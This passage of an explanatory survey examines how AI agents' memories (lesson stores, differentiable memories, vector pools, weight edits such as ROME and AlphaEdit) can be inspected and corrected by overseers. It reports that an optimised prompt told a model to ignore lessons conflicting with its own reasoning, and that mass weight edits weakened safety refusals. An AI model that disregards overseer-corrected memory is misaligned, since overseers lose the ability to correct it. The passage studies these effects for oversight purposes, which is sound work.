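|---|---|
| Rewrite old lessons | 43.2% |
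| Add lessons while seeing the old ones | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons while seeing the old ones | 64.0% |
| Add lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the correct solutions and write no lessons | 76.6% |

The table doesn't clearly support their conclusion that rewriting is the most damaging step. Forbidding rewriting raised accuracy by 6.8 points, which is no more than the typical variation between runs. Hiding the old lessons as well added another 20 points. Hiding the old lessons no longer helped when each update used eight examples instead of one, so the effect depends on how often the model updates.

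Hiding the old lessons isn't practical, because the model then has no way to avoid repeating them. In the runs with eight examples per update, the store grew to almost five times as many entries and eventually overflowed the context window. Allowing additions and deletions but no rewriting looks like a better compromise. It would also suit an overseer, because each lesson keeps its original wording until it is deleted. Less frequent updates also helped. With 32 examples per update and rewriting allowed, the model reached 59.0%.

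Rewriting can also make a rule vaguer while its vote count rises, as Zhang and colleagues found in a run of ExpeL on ALFWorld. The top rule began with 28 votes as specific advice for tasks that involve examining one object with another. By round 80 it had become a general planning tip. By round 200 it had 99 votes and was an instruction to "prioritize actions that directly advance the current subgoal", which any agent would do anyway. Most of these votes were for earlier wordings, because editing a rule raises its count and never resets it. An overseer who sorted the rules by votes would therefore see the least informative one first. ACE's counters could mislead in the same way if someone changed an entry's text and kept its identifier.

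### Do stronger models write better notes?

Zhang and colleagues gave four stronger models full control of their own memory through OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent. The models could inspect, revise and delete anything in it. The table shows their accuracy on 50 puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
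| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Claude Sonnet 5 ended 8 points above its no-memory level, so the original table's caption is wrong that every model fell back to that level or below. GPT-5.5 ended 10 points below its no-memory level, although the text names only DeepSeek V4 Pro as ending below. The decline from the best score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the highest of several noisy measurements will usually be higher than the last one. Comparing the last column with the first avoids this problem, but a 10-point difference is only five puzzles.

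Seven published memory systems, including ACE, Mem0 and Letta, also declined from their best scores in at least one test. ACE had the largest drop, on AppWorld, where it lost 50 points with GPT-5.4 mini and 10 with Claude Sonnet 5. The 50-point drop seems too large to be noise, and suggests that adding small entries with ordinary code, as ACE does, doesn't prevent such declines.

Long prompts don't explain the decline. Zhang and colleagues added other puzzles to a prompt until it reached about 790,000 tokens, and accuracy fell by less than 4 points.

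An automatic method for improving prompts recovered part of the loss, raising accuracy with a degraded memory from 47.9% to 66.3%. The resulting prompt instructed the model to treat any lesson as a tentative hint and ignore it if it conflicted with the model's own reasoning. This protects the agent from bad lessons, but it may also lead the agent to ignore lessons that an overseer has corrected.

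### What users can see of an assistant's notes

Consumer assistants write notes about their users too, and Claude and Gemini let people edit them. But a list of current notes doesn't show which observations the assistant discarded or merged.

Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, show how much such a list can hide. They audited Lita, a chat companion they had built, after nine colleagues had used it on Slack for about a month. Lita kept facts about each user, a model of each user's habits, and a first-person account of how it was changing. In the last two, a new observation that matched an existing entry was supposed to raise that entry's confidence score. When the store was full, the program would discard the entries with the lowest scores.

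Lita's program compared two entries by splitting them into words at the spaces and looking for at least three words in common. The entries were in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words, so the program treated each entry as a single word and never found a match. Every entry kept its initial confidence of 0.3, and the program discarded the oldest, losing 73.6% of its 402 observations about users' habits. It kept 12 of 61 observations about the person who talked to Lita most and 10 of 15 about the person who talked to Lita least.

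The users could list what Lita remembered and inferred about them, but the list didn't show any of this. They rated its memory of past conversations at 66.7% of the scale, which was fair, since all 253 stored facts had survived. They rated its understanding of their interests at 50%, even though the part of memory responsible had never worked as designed. Only one of the nine users agreed that Lita was changing through its conversations. The questionnaire was anonymous, so Ikeda and Ishikawa couldn't compare a person's ratings with what Lita had stored about them. Lita is also one small research system, and commercial assistants may not have the same fault. But Ikeda and Ishikawa found the problem only by reading the source code and logs, which users of a commercial assistant can't do.

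They also tested what a working comparison would have done with Lita's 184 entries about itself. A language model merged 0.5% of them when the criterion was that entries recorded the same realisation, and 25.5% when it was that an entry added nothing to an earlier one. Two people who applied the second criterion to 100 pairs of entries agreed barely more often than chance. So repairing the software would not have been enough, because someone would still have had to decide what counts as the same note.

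## Differentiable memories, or knowledge as numbers a network reads and writes

Rules, graphs, logs and notes keep knowledge in words or symbols, so a program that compares or merges entries depends on how people write them. Lita lost most of its observations because its program expected spaces between Japanese words. A differentiable memory avoids this kind of fault by leaving the format to training, which adjusts how a neural network writes numbers to the store and reads them. The memory is hard to inspect because nobody decides what any particular number means.

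### Reading and writing every row at once

*Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) describes an early differentiable memory. A neural network called the controller reads and writes a matrix in which each row is one memory location. An ordinary program reads one row by its address. Gradient training can't easily improve the choice of a single row, because it works by small adjustments and there is nothing between row 1 and row 2. The Neural Turing Machine (NTM) therefore reads all the rows at once, to different degrees.

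The controller produces a key *k*, a list of numbers that represents what to look for. Each row *M*(*i*) then receives a weight:

$$w(i) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, K[k, M(i)])}{\sum_j \exp(\beta\, K[k, M(j)])}$$

*K* is the cosine similarity between the key and the row. The number β, which also comes from the controller, sets how strongly the weights concentrate on the best match. This formula, a softmax, makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. The read returns a weighted sum of the rows:

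$$r = \sum_i w(i)\, M(i)$$

To write, the NTM first erases and then adds, using an erase vector *e* and an add vector *a*:

$$M(i) \leftarrow M(i)\,[1 - w(i)\,e] + w(i)\,a$$

Suppose the office agent had a memory with three rows, and the controller looked up the approver for the supplier's invoices with β = 5. The values below are made up, and the last column shows only two of the numbers in each row.

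| Row | Similarity to the key | Weight | Two of its numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 1.0 and 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.0 and 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The read returns 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.75 for the first number and 0.25 for the second. No row contains this pair, so an overseer can't point to one row as the agent's answer. Row 1 contributed the most, but changing row 2 or row 3 would also change what the controller receives.

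Suppose that on 5 March the controller writes the news about Eli with the same weights and an erase vector of ones. Row 1 keeps 30% of its old content, row 2 keeps 80% and row 3 keeps 90%. A second read with these weights would return a mixture of 54% new content (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²) and 46% old. Part of Dana's entry survives, and the edit also changes two other rows that may concern something else.

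The problem shrinks as the weights concentrate on one row. With β = 20 and the same similarities, row 1 would get a weight above 0.99, and the write would replace almost all of its contents while barely changing the other rows. How well a person can locate and edit an item therefore depends on how strongly the trained network concentrates these weights.

### What plots of the weights showed

Graves and colleagues trained an NTM on a simple task, copying sequences of up to 20 random vectors, and plotted its weights during a test. Almost all the weight fell on a single row at each step. The network wrote each vector to the next row along, returned to the start, and read the same rows in the same order. The pattern was clear enough for them to write out the procedure as a short program. The NTM moved along the rows using a second way of addressing, which shifts its previous weights to neighbouring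 rows.

The plots could also help explain an error. In another task, the network had to predict the next bit from the previous five, and it seemed to use separate rows to count what followed each pattern. In one wrong prediction, it appeared to have read the row for 01111 when the pattern was 01101. This is like an overseer finding that the office agent looked up the wrong supplier.

Read weights show where the network read but not what was stored there. When an NTM had to name the item that followed a given one in a list, its read weights suggested that it went straight to the right place. Graves and colleagues had to compare the stored vectors to discover that it found the item indirectly. After each item, it had written a compressed version of that item. When it received the query, it computed the same compressed version of the queried item, found the matching row and moved one row on.

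The type of controller also affects how much a person can learn from the matrix. A recurrent controller has its own internal memory, so some of the system's information may never enter the matrix. Graves and colleagues found that the reads and writes of a feedforward controller, which has no such memory, were usually easier to interpret. In all these experiments they reset the memory before each new sequence, so the NTM kept no record of earlier sequences.

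### Decoding a map of the London Underground

*Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne and colleagues, 2016) presented the Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC), the successor to the NTM. The DNC keeps a table of links that records the order in which it wrote to rows, so it can recall items in that order. It also keeps a usage number for each row, which helps it find free space.

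In one test, the DNC received 84 connections between Underground stations as triples, such as "Oxford Circus, Tottenham Court Road, Central". It then followed seven-step routes with an average accuracy of 98.8%, but its accuracy was only 55.3% when finding the shortest path between two stations four steps apart.

To read the memory, Graves and colleagues trained a decoder, a simple statistical classifier that learns which vectors go with which triples. It recovered the triple in each row. They could also decode the controller's key, which was a triple with the destination missing, and the row that the key matched contained the complete triple. In *Differentiable neural computers*, a post about this work, Wayne and Graves (2016) mention plotting which locations the network read to produce which answers. With the decoder, one can label those locations with station names and follow a journey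 step by step.

However, a decoder recovers only the kind of information it was trained to find. The DNC also learned a puzzle in which it moved numbered blocks to satisfy instructions such as "block 6 below block 2". It stored the instructions for several goals in memory rows before learning which goal to carry out. Graves and colleagues trained decoders to predict future moves from those rows and tested them on 800 episodes. The decoders predicted the first move for the chosen goal 89% of the time, compared with 17% from the frequency of the moves alone. The rows therefore also held the beginnings of a plan, which someone who decoded only the instructions would have missed. The decoding doesn't establish that the network relied on this information. Testing that would require changing the relevant vectors and seeing whether the DNC makes a different move.

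After reading a row, a DNC's controller can mark it as free, which lowers its usage number, but the content stays there until a later write replaces it. An overseer who took low usage to mean deletion could leave Dana's entry in place. In principle, a developer can overwrite any row directly, but needs a vector that the controller will interpret correctly.

The DNC's memory had at most 512 rows in these experiments, and the tasks were synthetic. Its designers thought real data would require thousands or millions of rows, and it would be harder to train a decoder for data without a known list of triples.

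### Titans and memory in changing weights

*Titans* (2025) describes models whose long-term memory is a small neural network with weights that keep changing while the model is in use. The models also have an attention mechanism that covers only a limited stretch of recent text, and fixed parameters that store knowledge about the task.

The memory learns to associate one representation of the text with another. If it does this badly for a new piece of input, the error has a large gradient, and the model treats the input as surprising. In outline, the update works as follows:

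$$S_t = \eta S_{t-1} - \theta \nabla \ell(M_{t-1}; x_t)$$

$$M_t = (1-\alpha) M_{t-1} + S_t$$

Here *M* is the memory's weights, ℓ is its error on the input *x*, and *S* is the surprise accumulated over successive steps. The numbers η and θ set how much past and present surprise count, and α makes older content fade. This applies gradient descent with momentum and weight decay, a common way to train neural networks, while the memory is in use. For an agent used to Dana's approvals, another one would probably change the weights little, but the message about Eli might change them a lot.

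One update can alter every weight in the memory, so an overseer has no single row to inspect. Logging the size of each update could show which message had a large effect, but not what the memory learned from it. The practical way to find that out is to ask the model questions.

Subtracting a message's update doesn't remove its influence either, because the model computed later updates from weights that already included it. A developer could restore a copy saved before the message and reprocess everything that came after it, which is exact but slow. Fading doesn't help much because it isn't selective. If α were always 0.01, about 37% of an update's direct contribution would remain after 100 steps, whether or not the update was correct.

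*ATLAS* (2025) follows the same approach but measures surprise over a window of text instead of the current input alone. An event can be worth remembering even if not every word of it is surprising. According to the paper, typically nothing carries over once someone clears the memory, so clearing it removes a mistake along with everything else. Such a memory, as normally used, would also forget about Eli between one context and the next.

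Independent researchers had difficulty reproducing the design. *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that the original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear, and it offers a simpler implementation as a reference. An overseer needs a full specification of how a memory updates itself before checking how it works.

### Pools of memory vectors

MemoryLLM and its successor M+ store the vectors that the model's layers produce while it reads a text, and leave the model's weights unchanged. *MemDefrag* (Yan, Mao and Guo, 2026) describes the basic version, in which the model processes a new passage once and the program adds the resulting vectors from each layer to a pool. When a question arrives, the model's layers receive the pool as though it were earlier text. Yan and colleagues call such a pool latent, while *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists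 MemoryLLM and M+ with Titans as parametric.

In the basic version, the model processes each passage without access to the earlier ones, so if the program records which vectors came from which passage, deleting one passage's vectors removes everything it added to the pool. This is almost as clean as deleting a line from a file, and much better than what Titans allows. But MemoryLLM and M+ make room for new material by dropping vectors at random, separately in each layer. A passage might then remain in some layers and not in others, and an overseer couldn't easily tell whether the model still retained it.

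Yan and colleagues also looked for a way to tell which passage a model uses. For each question, they gave Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters, 32 layers) 20 passages, one of which contained the answer. They computed the average attention that each passage's vectors received from the last token of the question. In layer 13, the relevant passage ranked first by this measure in 85.6% of cases and among the top three in 95.7%. The office agent could log this ranking with every decision so that a person could check whether the passage about Eli was near the top.

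The log would be good evidence of which passages the model attended to, but weaker evidence of why it gave its answer. In most of layers 13 to 20, attention to the relevant passage and answer accuracy fell together as the pool grew, with correlations above 0.95. Both could have fallen for another reason, such as a mismatch between the vectors' positions and those the model expects. Removing the passage and asking again would directly test whether the answer depends on it.

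MemDefrag uses the ranking to pass on only the most relevant passages, with the best match closest to the question. After 50 updates, a model with MemDefrag correctly answered 43.0% of questions about what it had stored, compared with 17.4% for MemoryLLM and 17.6% for M+. These are the developers' own results, and even the best figure is low for an agent that has to remember who approves an invoice. In the basic pool, accuracy fell sharply once the stored passages exceeded about 2,000 tokens, a few pages of text.

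People still can't read the vectors as text, so they would have to keep the original passages to know what each group of vectors is supposed to contain.

### Memory layers and Engram

Memory layers replace some of a language model's ordinary layers with a very large table, in which each row holds a key and a value. For each token, the model compares its current state with the keys and reads only the few rows that match best. A developer can log which rows the model reads. But training doesn't guarantee that each row corresponds to one fact, so a fact can depend on several rows and a row can contribute to many facts.

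A developer can therefore train on a new fact while changing only a few rows. One method updates only the rows that the new text uses much more often than ordinary text does. The developer knows which numbers changed, but the update may still affect unrelated facts that use the same rows, so someone has to test for that, as with edits to a model's ordinary weights.

Engram, which DeepSeek introduced in 2026, makes the rows even easier to locate. It runs the last few tokens through a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns them into row numbers. Anyone with the software can work out which rows a phrase such as "approved by Dana" will fetch, without running the language model. The rest of the context then determines how much the model uses those rows.

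Different phrases can hash to the same row, so blanking a row to remove one phrase could damage another. The rows also contain trained vectors, not text, and the model's ordinary weights may hold the same knowledge. A more basic limitation for the office agent is that both kinds of table get their content from training, so a message that arrives on 5 March doesn't change them unless someone trains the model again. The tables are more like a model's general knowledge than an agent's record of what it has learned on the job.

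### Turning vectors back into text

*NextMem* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach, with a latent memory that a program can convert back into words. It compresses a passage into 15 vectors. The language model Qwen3-8B does both the encoding and the decoding, with a small set of added weights for each.

Training has two stages. First, the model learns to repeat a passage after a special marker. Then the decoder stays fixed, and the encoder learns to replace the passage with vectors, one block of text at a time, so that the decoder can still reproduce the missing words. Without this second stage, decoding failed almost completely.

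The table compares the decoded text with the original and shows how often the model answered questions correctly from the vectors, from the decoded text and from the original. F1 measures how many words two texts share, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Benchmark | F1 of decoded text | Vectors | Decoded text | Original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.98 | 51.8% | 80.7% | 93.5% |
| SQuAD | 0.89 | 32.2% | 75.7% | 93.4% |
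| LoCoMo | 0.96 | 28.7% | 54.1% | 69.9% |
| LongMemEval | 0.94 | 19.7% | 54.0% | 69.7% |

The first column is encouraging because an overseer could decode NextMem's records and read most of what they contain. For comparison, DyPRAG, which turns passages into added model weights, scored only 0.09 on LoCoMo, although its designers didn't build it for decoding.

Decoded text can have a high F1 score and still contain serious errors. "Dana approves the supplier's invoices" and "Eli approves the supplier's invoices" share four of their five words but name different people. Answers from decoded text were 13 to 18 points less accurate than answers from the original text, which suggests that some of the lost words mattered. The texts in the two tests may have differed in length, so the comparison is rough.

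The gap between the second and third columns is more troubling for inspection. On LongMemEval, the model could answer only about a fifth of the questions from the vectors, but more than half after decoding them. Someone who read the decoded text would therefore overestimate what an agent could do with the vectors alone. An older system, ICAE, showed the opposite pattern on LoCoMo, where it answered 54.1% of the questions directly from its vectors but its decoded text scored only 0.70. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between accurate reconstruction and direct use. But ICAE used 128 vectors rather than 15, so comparing the two systems doesn't isolate the cause.

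#### Can one change a single vector?

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether particular vectors hold particular sentences. They took a paragraph of eight sentences, replaced the names and other entities in one sentence after another, and encoded the paragraph again each time. Changes early in the text mostly affected the first vectors, and changes further into the text affected later vectors. The researchers describe this order as crucial for fine-grained editing.

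This is promising, but the experiment changed the text and observed the vectors. An editor would do the reverse, changing one vector and checking that only the intended sentence changes. It is safer to decode the whole record, correct the text and encode it again. This could replace Dana with Eli, but any decoding mistake would go into the new record, so the editor should check every sentence, not just the corrected one. If the original text is available, it is better to edit that.

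### What designers gain from unreadable memory

The strongest practical reason for these designs is that they avoid making the model read the same text repeatedly. At each step, an agent's model has to process whatever notes are in the prompt. An agent that carries 2,000 tokens of notes through 50 steps processes 100,000 tokens of notes, unless it can reuse earlier computation. Yang and colleagues explain that latent and parametric memories avoid this repeated reading because they act on the model's computation directly. A passage in NextMem takes up 15 positions in the context window instead of roughly 128.

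That saving is in the model's work, not in disk space. Each of Qwen3-8B's vectors has 4,096 numbers, so 15 of them take about 30 kilobytes even at 4 bits per number, while the original passage would fit in one kilobyte. The saving in context disappears if the agent decodes the passage before using it, which is how NextMem worked best.

Some of the designs need no separate search. Titans applies its memory as it processes text, so no similarity search can leave out the message about Eli, though the memory may still fail to recall it. M+ and NextMem do search, M+ with a trained retriever and NextMem by comparing its vectors with the question. On LoCoMo, NextMem found a relevant passage among its top five results for 43.8% of the questions, compared with 80.1% for BGE, an ordinary embedding model.

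Training the memory together with the network can also produce abilities that nobody had to program. Nobody gave the DNC a schema or rules for merging entries, but it reached 98.8% accuracy on randomly generated graphs in the easiest Underground-style task. The best standard recurrent network without an external memory averaged 37% and never got past the first level. A developer could also enlarge the DNC's memory without retraining the network.

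Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) make the opposing case on governance grounds in *Learning to Remember*. They rate "parametric" memory, in which they include stored activations as well as weights, as having the weakest support for audits and deletion. The designs vary more than this rating suggests, since a developer can delete a passage exactly from a basic vector pool but not from Titans. Even with the better designs, though, an overseer of the office agent would need extra records. Keeping the original messages beside the vectors would show what the agent received and when, and would allow someone to rebuild a faulty record, but it wouldn't show what the model had retained from those messages on 3 March.

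## Editing facts stored in a model's weights

A language model can also hold facts in its weights, without a separate store. Suppose that in February the company trained the office agent's model on its old emails. The model now tends to answer "Dana" when asked who approves the supplier's invoices. On 5 March an overseer would have no entry to open and correct. They could train the model further on text about Eli, which may disturb other knowledge, or calculate a small change to particular weights, which researchers call a model edit. A model edit requires access to the weights, so a company that uses a model through another firm's service can't make one alone.

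### Feed-forward layers as stores of keys and values

Most language models are transformers, in which two kinds of layer alternate. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers process the vector at each position separately. The feed-forward layers contain about two-thirds of the parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, point out that such a layer works much like a differentiable memory:

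$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The layer compares the current vector *x* with each key *k* to get a score, and *f* turns negative scores into zero. The output is the sum of the values *v*, each weighted by its key's score. The Neural Turing Machine reads its rows in nearly the same way, except that its weights must add up to 1.

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 pairs of keys and values in each layer. For 160 randomly chosen keys, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students found at least one pattern in the texts for every key. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to wording, such as a particular last word, and keys in the upper layers mostly responded to topics. One key in layer 16, for example, responded to text about TV shows. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable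 as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that these pairs are almost as easy to interpret as the output of sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that researchers train to break a model's vectors into readable parts.

Even a readable pair does not hold a whole fact by itself. A typical text activated hundreds of pairs in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single pair. Finding a key that responds to the supplier's name would therefore not show an overseer where the model stores "Dana".

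### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the calculations that matter when a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the program saves every internal vector.
2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and "Seattle" becomes less probable.
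3. In the restored run, the noise stays but the program puts back one saved vector. If "Seattle" becomes more probable again, that vector carried information about the answer.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could complete correctly. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring one vector at the last token of the name, around layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points on average. Restoring only the feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve stored facts about the subject, and that later attention layers carry the result to the end of the prompt.

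Those last two figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers at a time, because restoring the output of a single feed-forward layer had almost no effect. They are also averages, and some facts don't fit the pattern. With "Windows Media Player", for example, the first word triggered the lookup of Microsoft, not the last. The method therefore narrows a fact down to a region of the model, which is much less precise than a row in a table.

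### ROME's update, step by step

The same paper introduces Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one weight matrix in one of these middle layers. ROME treats the matrix *W* as a memory that turns a key *k* into a value *Wk*. Each key is the whole list of activations that the layer computes before multiplying by *W*, which differs from how Geva and colleagues define keys.

To edit the fact about the supplier, ROME first needs a key and a value:

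- The key *k*\* is the list of activations at the last token of the supplier's name, averaged over 50 short random openings.
- The value *v*\* comes from gradient descent, which searches for an output vector that makes the model answer "Eli". A second term in the search keeps the model's continuation of "the supplier is a" close to what it was, so that the edit changes the approver without changing what kind of thing the supplier is.

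The remaining problem is to find a new matrix *Ŵ* that returns *v*\* for *k*\* and disturbs everything else as little as possible. Let the columns of *K* and *V* be the keys and values that the layer already stores. ROME assumes that training has made *W* the best possible fit to them, in the sense of least squares. Such a fit satisfies

$$WC = VK^T, \quad \text{where } C = KK^T$$

Requiring that *Ŵk*\* = *v*\* adds one term, with an unknown vector Λ:

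$$\hat{W}C = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes *V*, which nobody knows:

$$(\hat{W} - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^T$$

Multiplying by the inverse of *C* gives the update, and inserting *k*\* gives Λ:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

The change is a rank-one matrix, meaning one column vector times one row vector. *K* is also unknown, but the formula requires only *C*, a summary of which keys occur together. Meng and colleagues estimated *C* by running Wikipedia text through the model.

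#### How much an edit disturbs other facts

The formula also predicts what happens to any other key *k*. Its output shifts by the same vector as the edited output, multiplied by the fraction

$$\frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

Suppose *C* is the identity matrix, the supplier's key is (1, 0), and another supplier, whose invoices Dana still approves, has the key (0.6, 0.8). The fraction is then 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the edit changes the second supplier's answer in the same way as the first's, but by 60% as much.

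Suppose one number in the output measures how strongly the model favors Eli over Dana as its answer, and this number starts at −5 for both suppliers. An edit raises it by 10 for the first supplier, to +5, but also by 6 for the second, to +1, so the model now names Eli for both.

An estimate of *C* helps here. If *C* comes from the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and nine copies of (0.6, 0.8), the fraction falls from 0.6 to about 0.09. The second supplier's number ends at about −4.1, and the model's answer is still Dana. ROME therefore protects a fact better when it resembles common text, and a company's internal arrangements are unlikely to be common on Wikipedia.

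### How researchers score an edit

To test edits, Meng and colleagues made a dataset called CounterFact, with 21,919 false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". The statements are false so that a model can't pass by already knowing them. Most later work uses three of their scores:

- **Success on the edited prompt** (efficacy) is the share of edits after which the model finds the new answer more probable than the old one.
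- **Success on paraphrases** (generalisation) is the same share for reworded prompts.
- **Success on neighbours** (specificity) is the share of prompts about similar subjects, such as other physicists, for which the true answer stays more probable than the newly inserted one.

In terms of the five tests, the neighbour score measures whether an edit is local, and the other two scores measure whether behaviour follows the edit in the simplest case. The table shows results on CounterFact, in percent. The first three rows are now mainly of historical interest.

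| Model and method | Number of edits | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbours | Neighbours before editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 1 at a time | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 78.1 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 10,000 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 83.5 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 10,000 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 2,000 | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 | 89.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 2,000 | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 | 89.5 |

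ROME did very well when each edit was made to a fresh copy of the model. Fine-tuning one layer also reached 100.0% on the edited prompts, but it lowered the neighbour score to 40.4%. When edits were made to the same model, ROME began to degrade at 32 edits, and after 10,000 its scores were close to chance.

MEMIT is the successor to ROME. As Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, explain, it inserts many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers, six of them in GPT-J. Instead of forcing each new answer exactly, it minimises the total error on old and new facts together:

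$$\Delta = R K_1^T (C_0 + K_1 K_1^T)^{-1}$$

The columns of *K*₁ are the new keys, and *R* is the difference between the desired values and those the layer currently returns. *C*₀ corresponds to *C* in ROME, multiplied by a setting that controls how strongly to protect old knowledge. MEMIT is still a standard method, and *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses it to represent its family.

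Both methods edit only facts of the form "subject, relation, object". According to the MEMIT paper, MEMIT doesn't cover procedures, temporal reasoning or even symmetric relations. If the office agent's model had learned from the emails that Dana approves up to €5,000 except while she is on leave, neither method could directly change the limit or the exception.

### Tracing doesn't predict where an edit works

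In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found little support for locating a fact in a model's weights and then editing it there. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and then edited each fact at several layers. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, edits worked slightly worse for facts that tracing had placed there (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

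Part of the reason may be that the success of an edit hardly depended on the fact being edited, since ROME achieved over 96% of the possible improvement at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. But they obtained similar results with other editing methods, measures and datasets. They also designed a version of the editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible. Tracing then had some predictive value, but always editing an early or middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

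So a successful edit gives an overseer no evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer. The edit may only override the fact, and "Dana" could still be present elsewhere in the model and appear in the answer to a different question.

### Consequences the edit should have had

A model that names Eli as the approver should also give different answers to some related questions. Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these consequences ripple effects and provide a benchmark for them, RippleEdits. It checks both what should change and what shouldn't. In the office, the checks would include the following:

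- The supplier's invoices are now among the things Eli approves.
- The manager of the person who approves the supplier's invoices is now Eli's manager.
- The answer is the same under the supplier's trading name.
- The supplier's address is still what it was.

The method that did best on the benchmark put the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights. This result is from 2023, but the mechanism of ROME suggests why weight edits have difficulty. An edit spreads to other facts according to how similar their keys are, and a fact's logical consequences needn't have similar keys. "What does Eli approve?" makes the model look up Eli's key, which the edit to the supplier's key was designed not to affect. Meng and colleagues found that even a fact and its reversal need separate edits. Another supplier with a similar name might have a very similar key, although nothing about it follows from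 the change. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) investigates whether similarity between two facts' gradients predicts how an edit to one affects the other.

A method that fails on most facts can still score well on RippleEdits, because the benchmark scores consequences only for edits that took hold, and those may be the few easy ones. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a rerun with 100 edits on models that generate text by filling in masked words, and on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 for comparison. Between 18 and 99 cases remained to be scored, depending on the condition.

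### Thousands of edits to one model

An office agent would need corrections every few weeks throughout its use, so the damage from each edit could add up. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that editing GPT-J one fact at a time steadily lowered its neighbour score with both ROME and MEMIT. The model also lost earlier edits, though just over a third as many with MEMIT as with ROME.

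*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) aims to prevent this by removing from each update every component that would affect a protected set of keys. The remaining update lies in the null space of those keys, so multiplying it by any of them gives exactly zero. In the example with two suppliers, protecting the key (0.6, 0.8) would keep the second supplier's number at −5, however large the edit.

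This protection can worsen an edit's side effects on keys outside the set. Continuing the example, the table below shows how far two other numbers shift when an edit shifts the first supplier's number by 10. It ignores a term that AlphaEdit adds to keep updates small.

| Method | Protected key (0.6, 0.8) | Unprotected key (0.6, −0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, with the identity matrix | 6 | 6 |
| ROME, with the estimated *C* | 0.9 | 11.1 |
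| Null-space projection | 0 | 12 |

In two dimensions, an edit that avoids one key has to point partly towards another. Real keys have thousands of dimensions, so there is far more room, but it is still limited, and someone has to choose which facts to protect. Fang and colleagues can't list everything a model knows, so they sample 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. They also treat small but non-zero effects on these facts as zero.

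These approximations probably explain why AlphaEdit's neighbour score fell from 89.5% to 67.9% after 2,000 edits, despite a proof that it leaves protected knowledge unchanged. That score is still much better than MEMIT's on the same model.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the experiment and got almost identical scores (99.3%, 93.4% and 69.0%). They then continued up to 10,000 edits, and found that performance was stable up to 3,000 and deteriorated after about 5,000. AlphaEdit's advantage also didn't carry over evenly to newer model families, such as Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Phi-3. Some of these arrange their weights differently from the models Fang and colleagues wrote the software for.

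In tests unrelated to the edited facts, large numbers of edits reduced the models' general competence and impaired their refusals, which were measured with the safety benchmark XSTest. An overseer who only wants to update facts could therefore weaken a safeguard without noticing, unless they rerun the safety tests after editing.

One office might need only a few thousand edits over several years, but the neighbour score had already dropped by about a quarter after 2,000. Neither paper tests whether an agent can still do its job after that many edits.

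### What an edited model writes

The three scores compare the probabilities of two given answers, so a model can score well and still fail at writing its own text, which an agent has to do. In the tests of MEMIT, a model given ordinary further training on 10,000 facts scored 99.4% on the edited prompts but could no longer produce usable text and mostly repeated itself.

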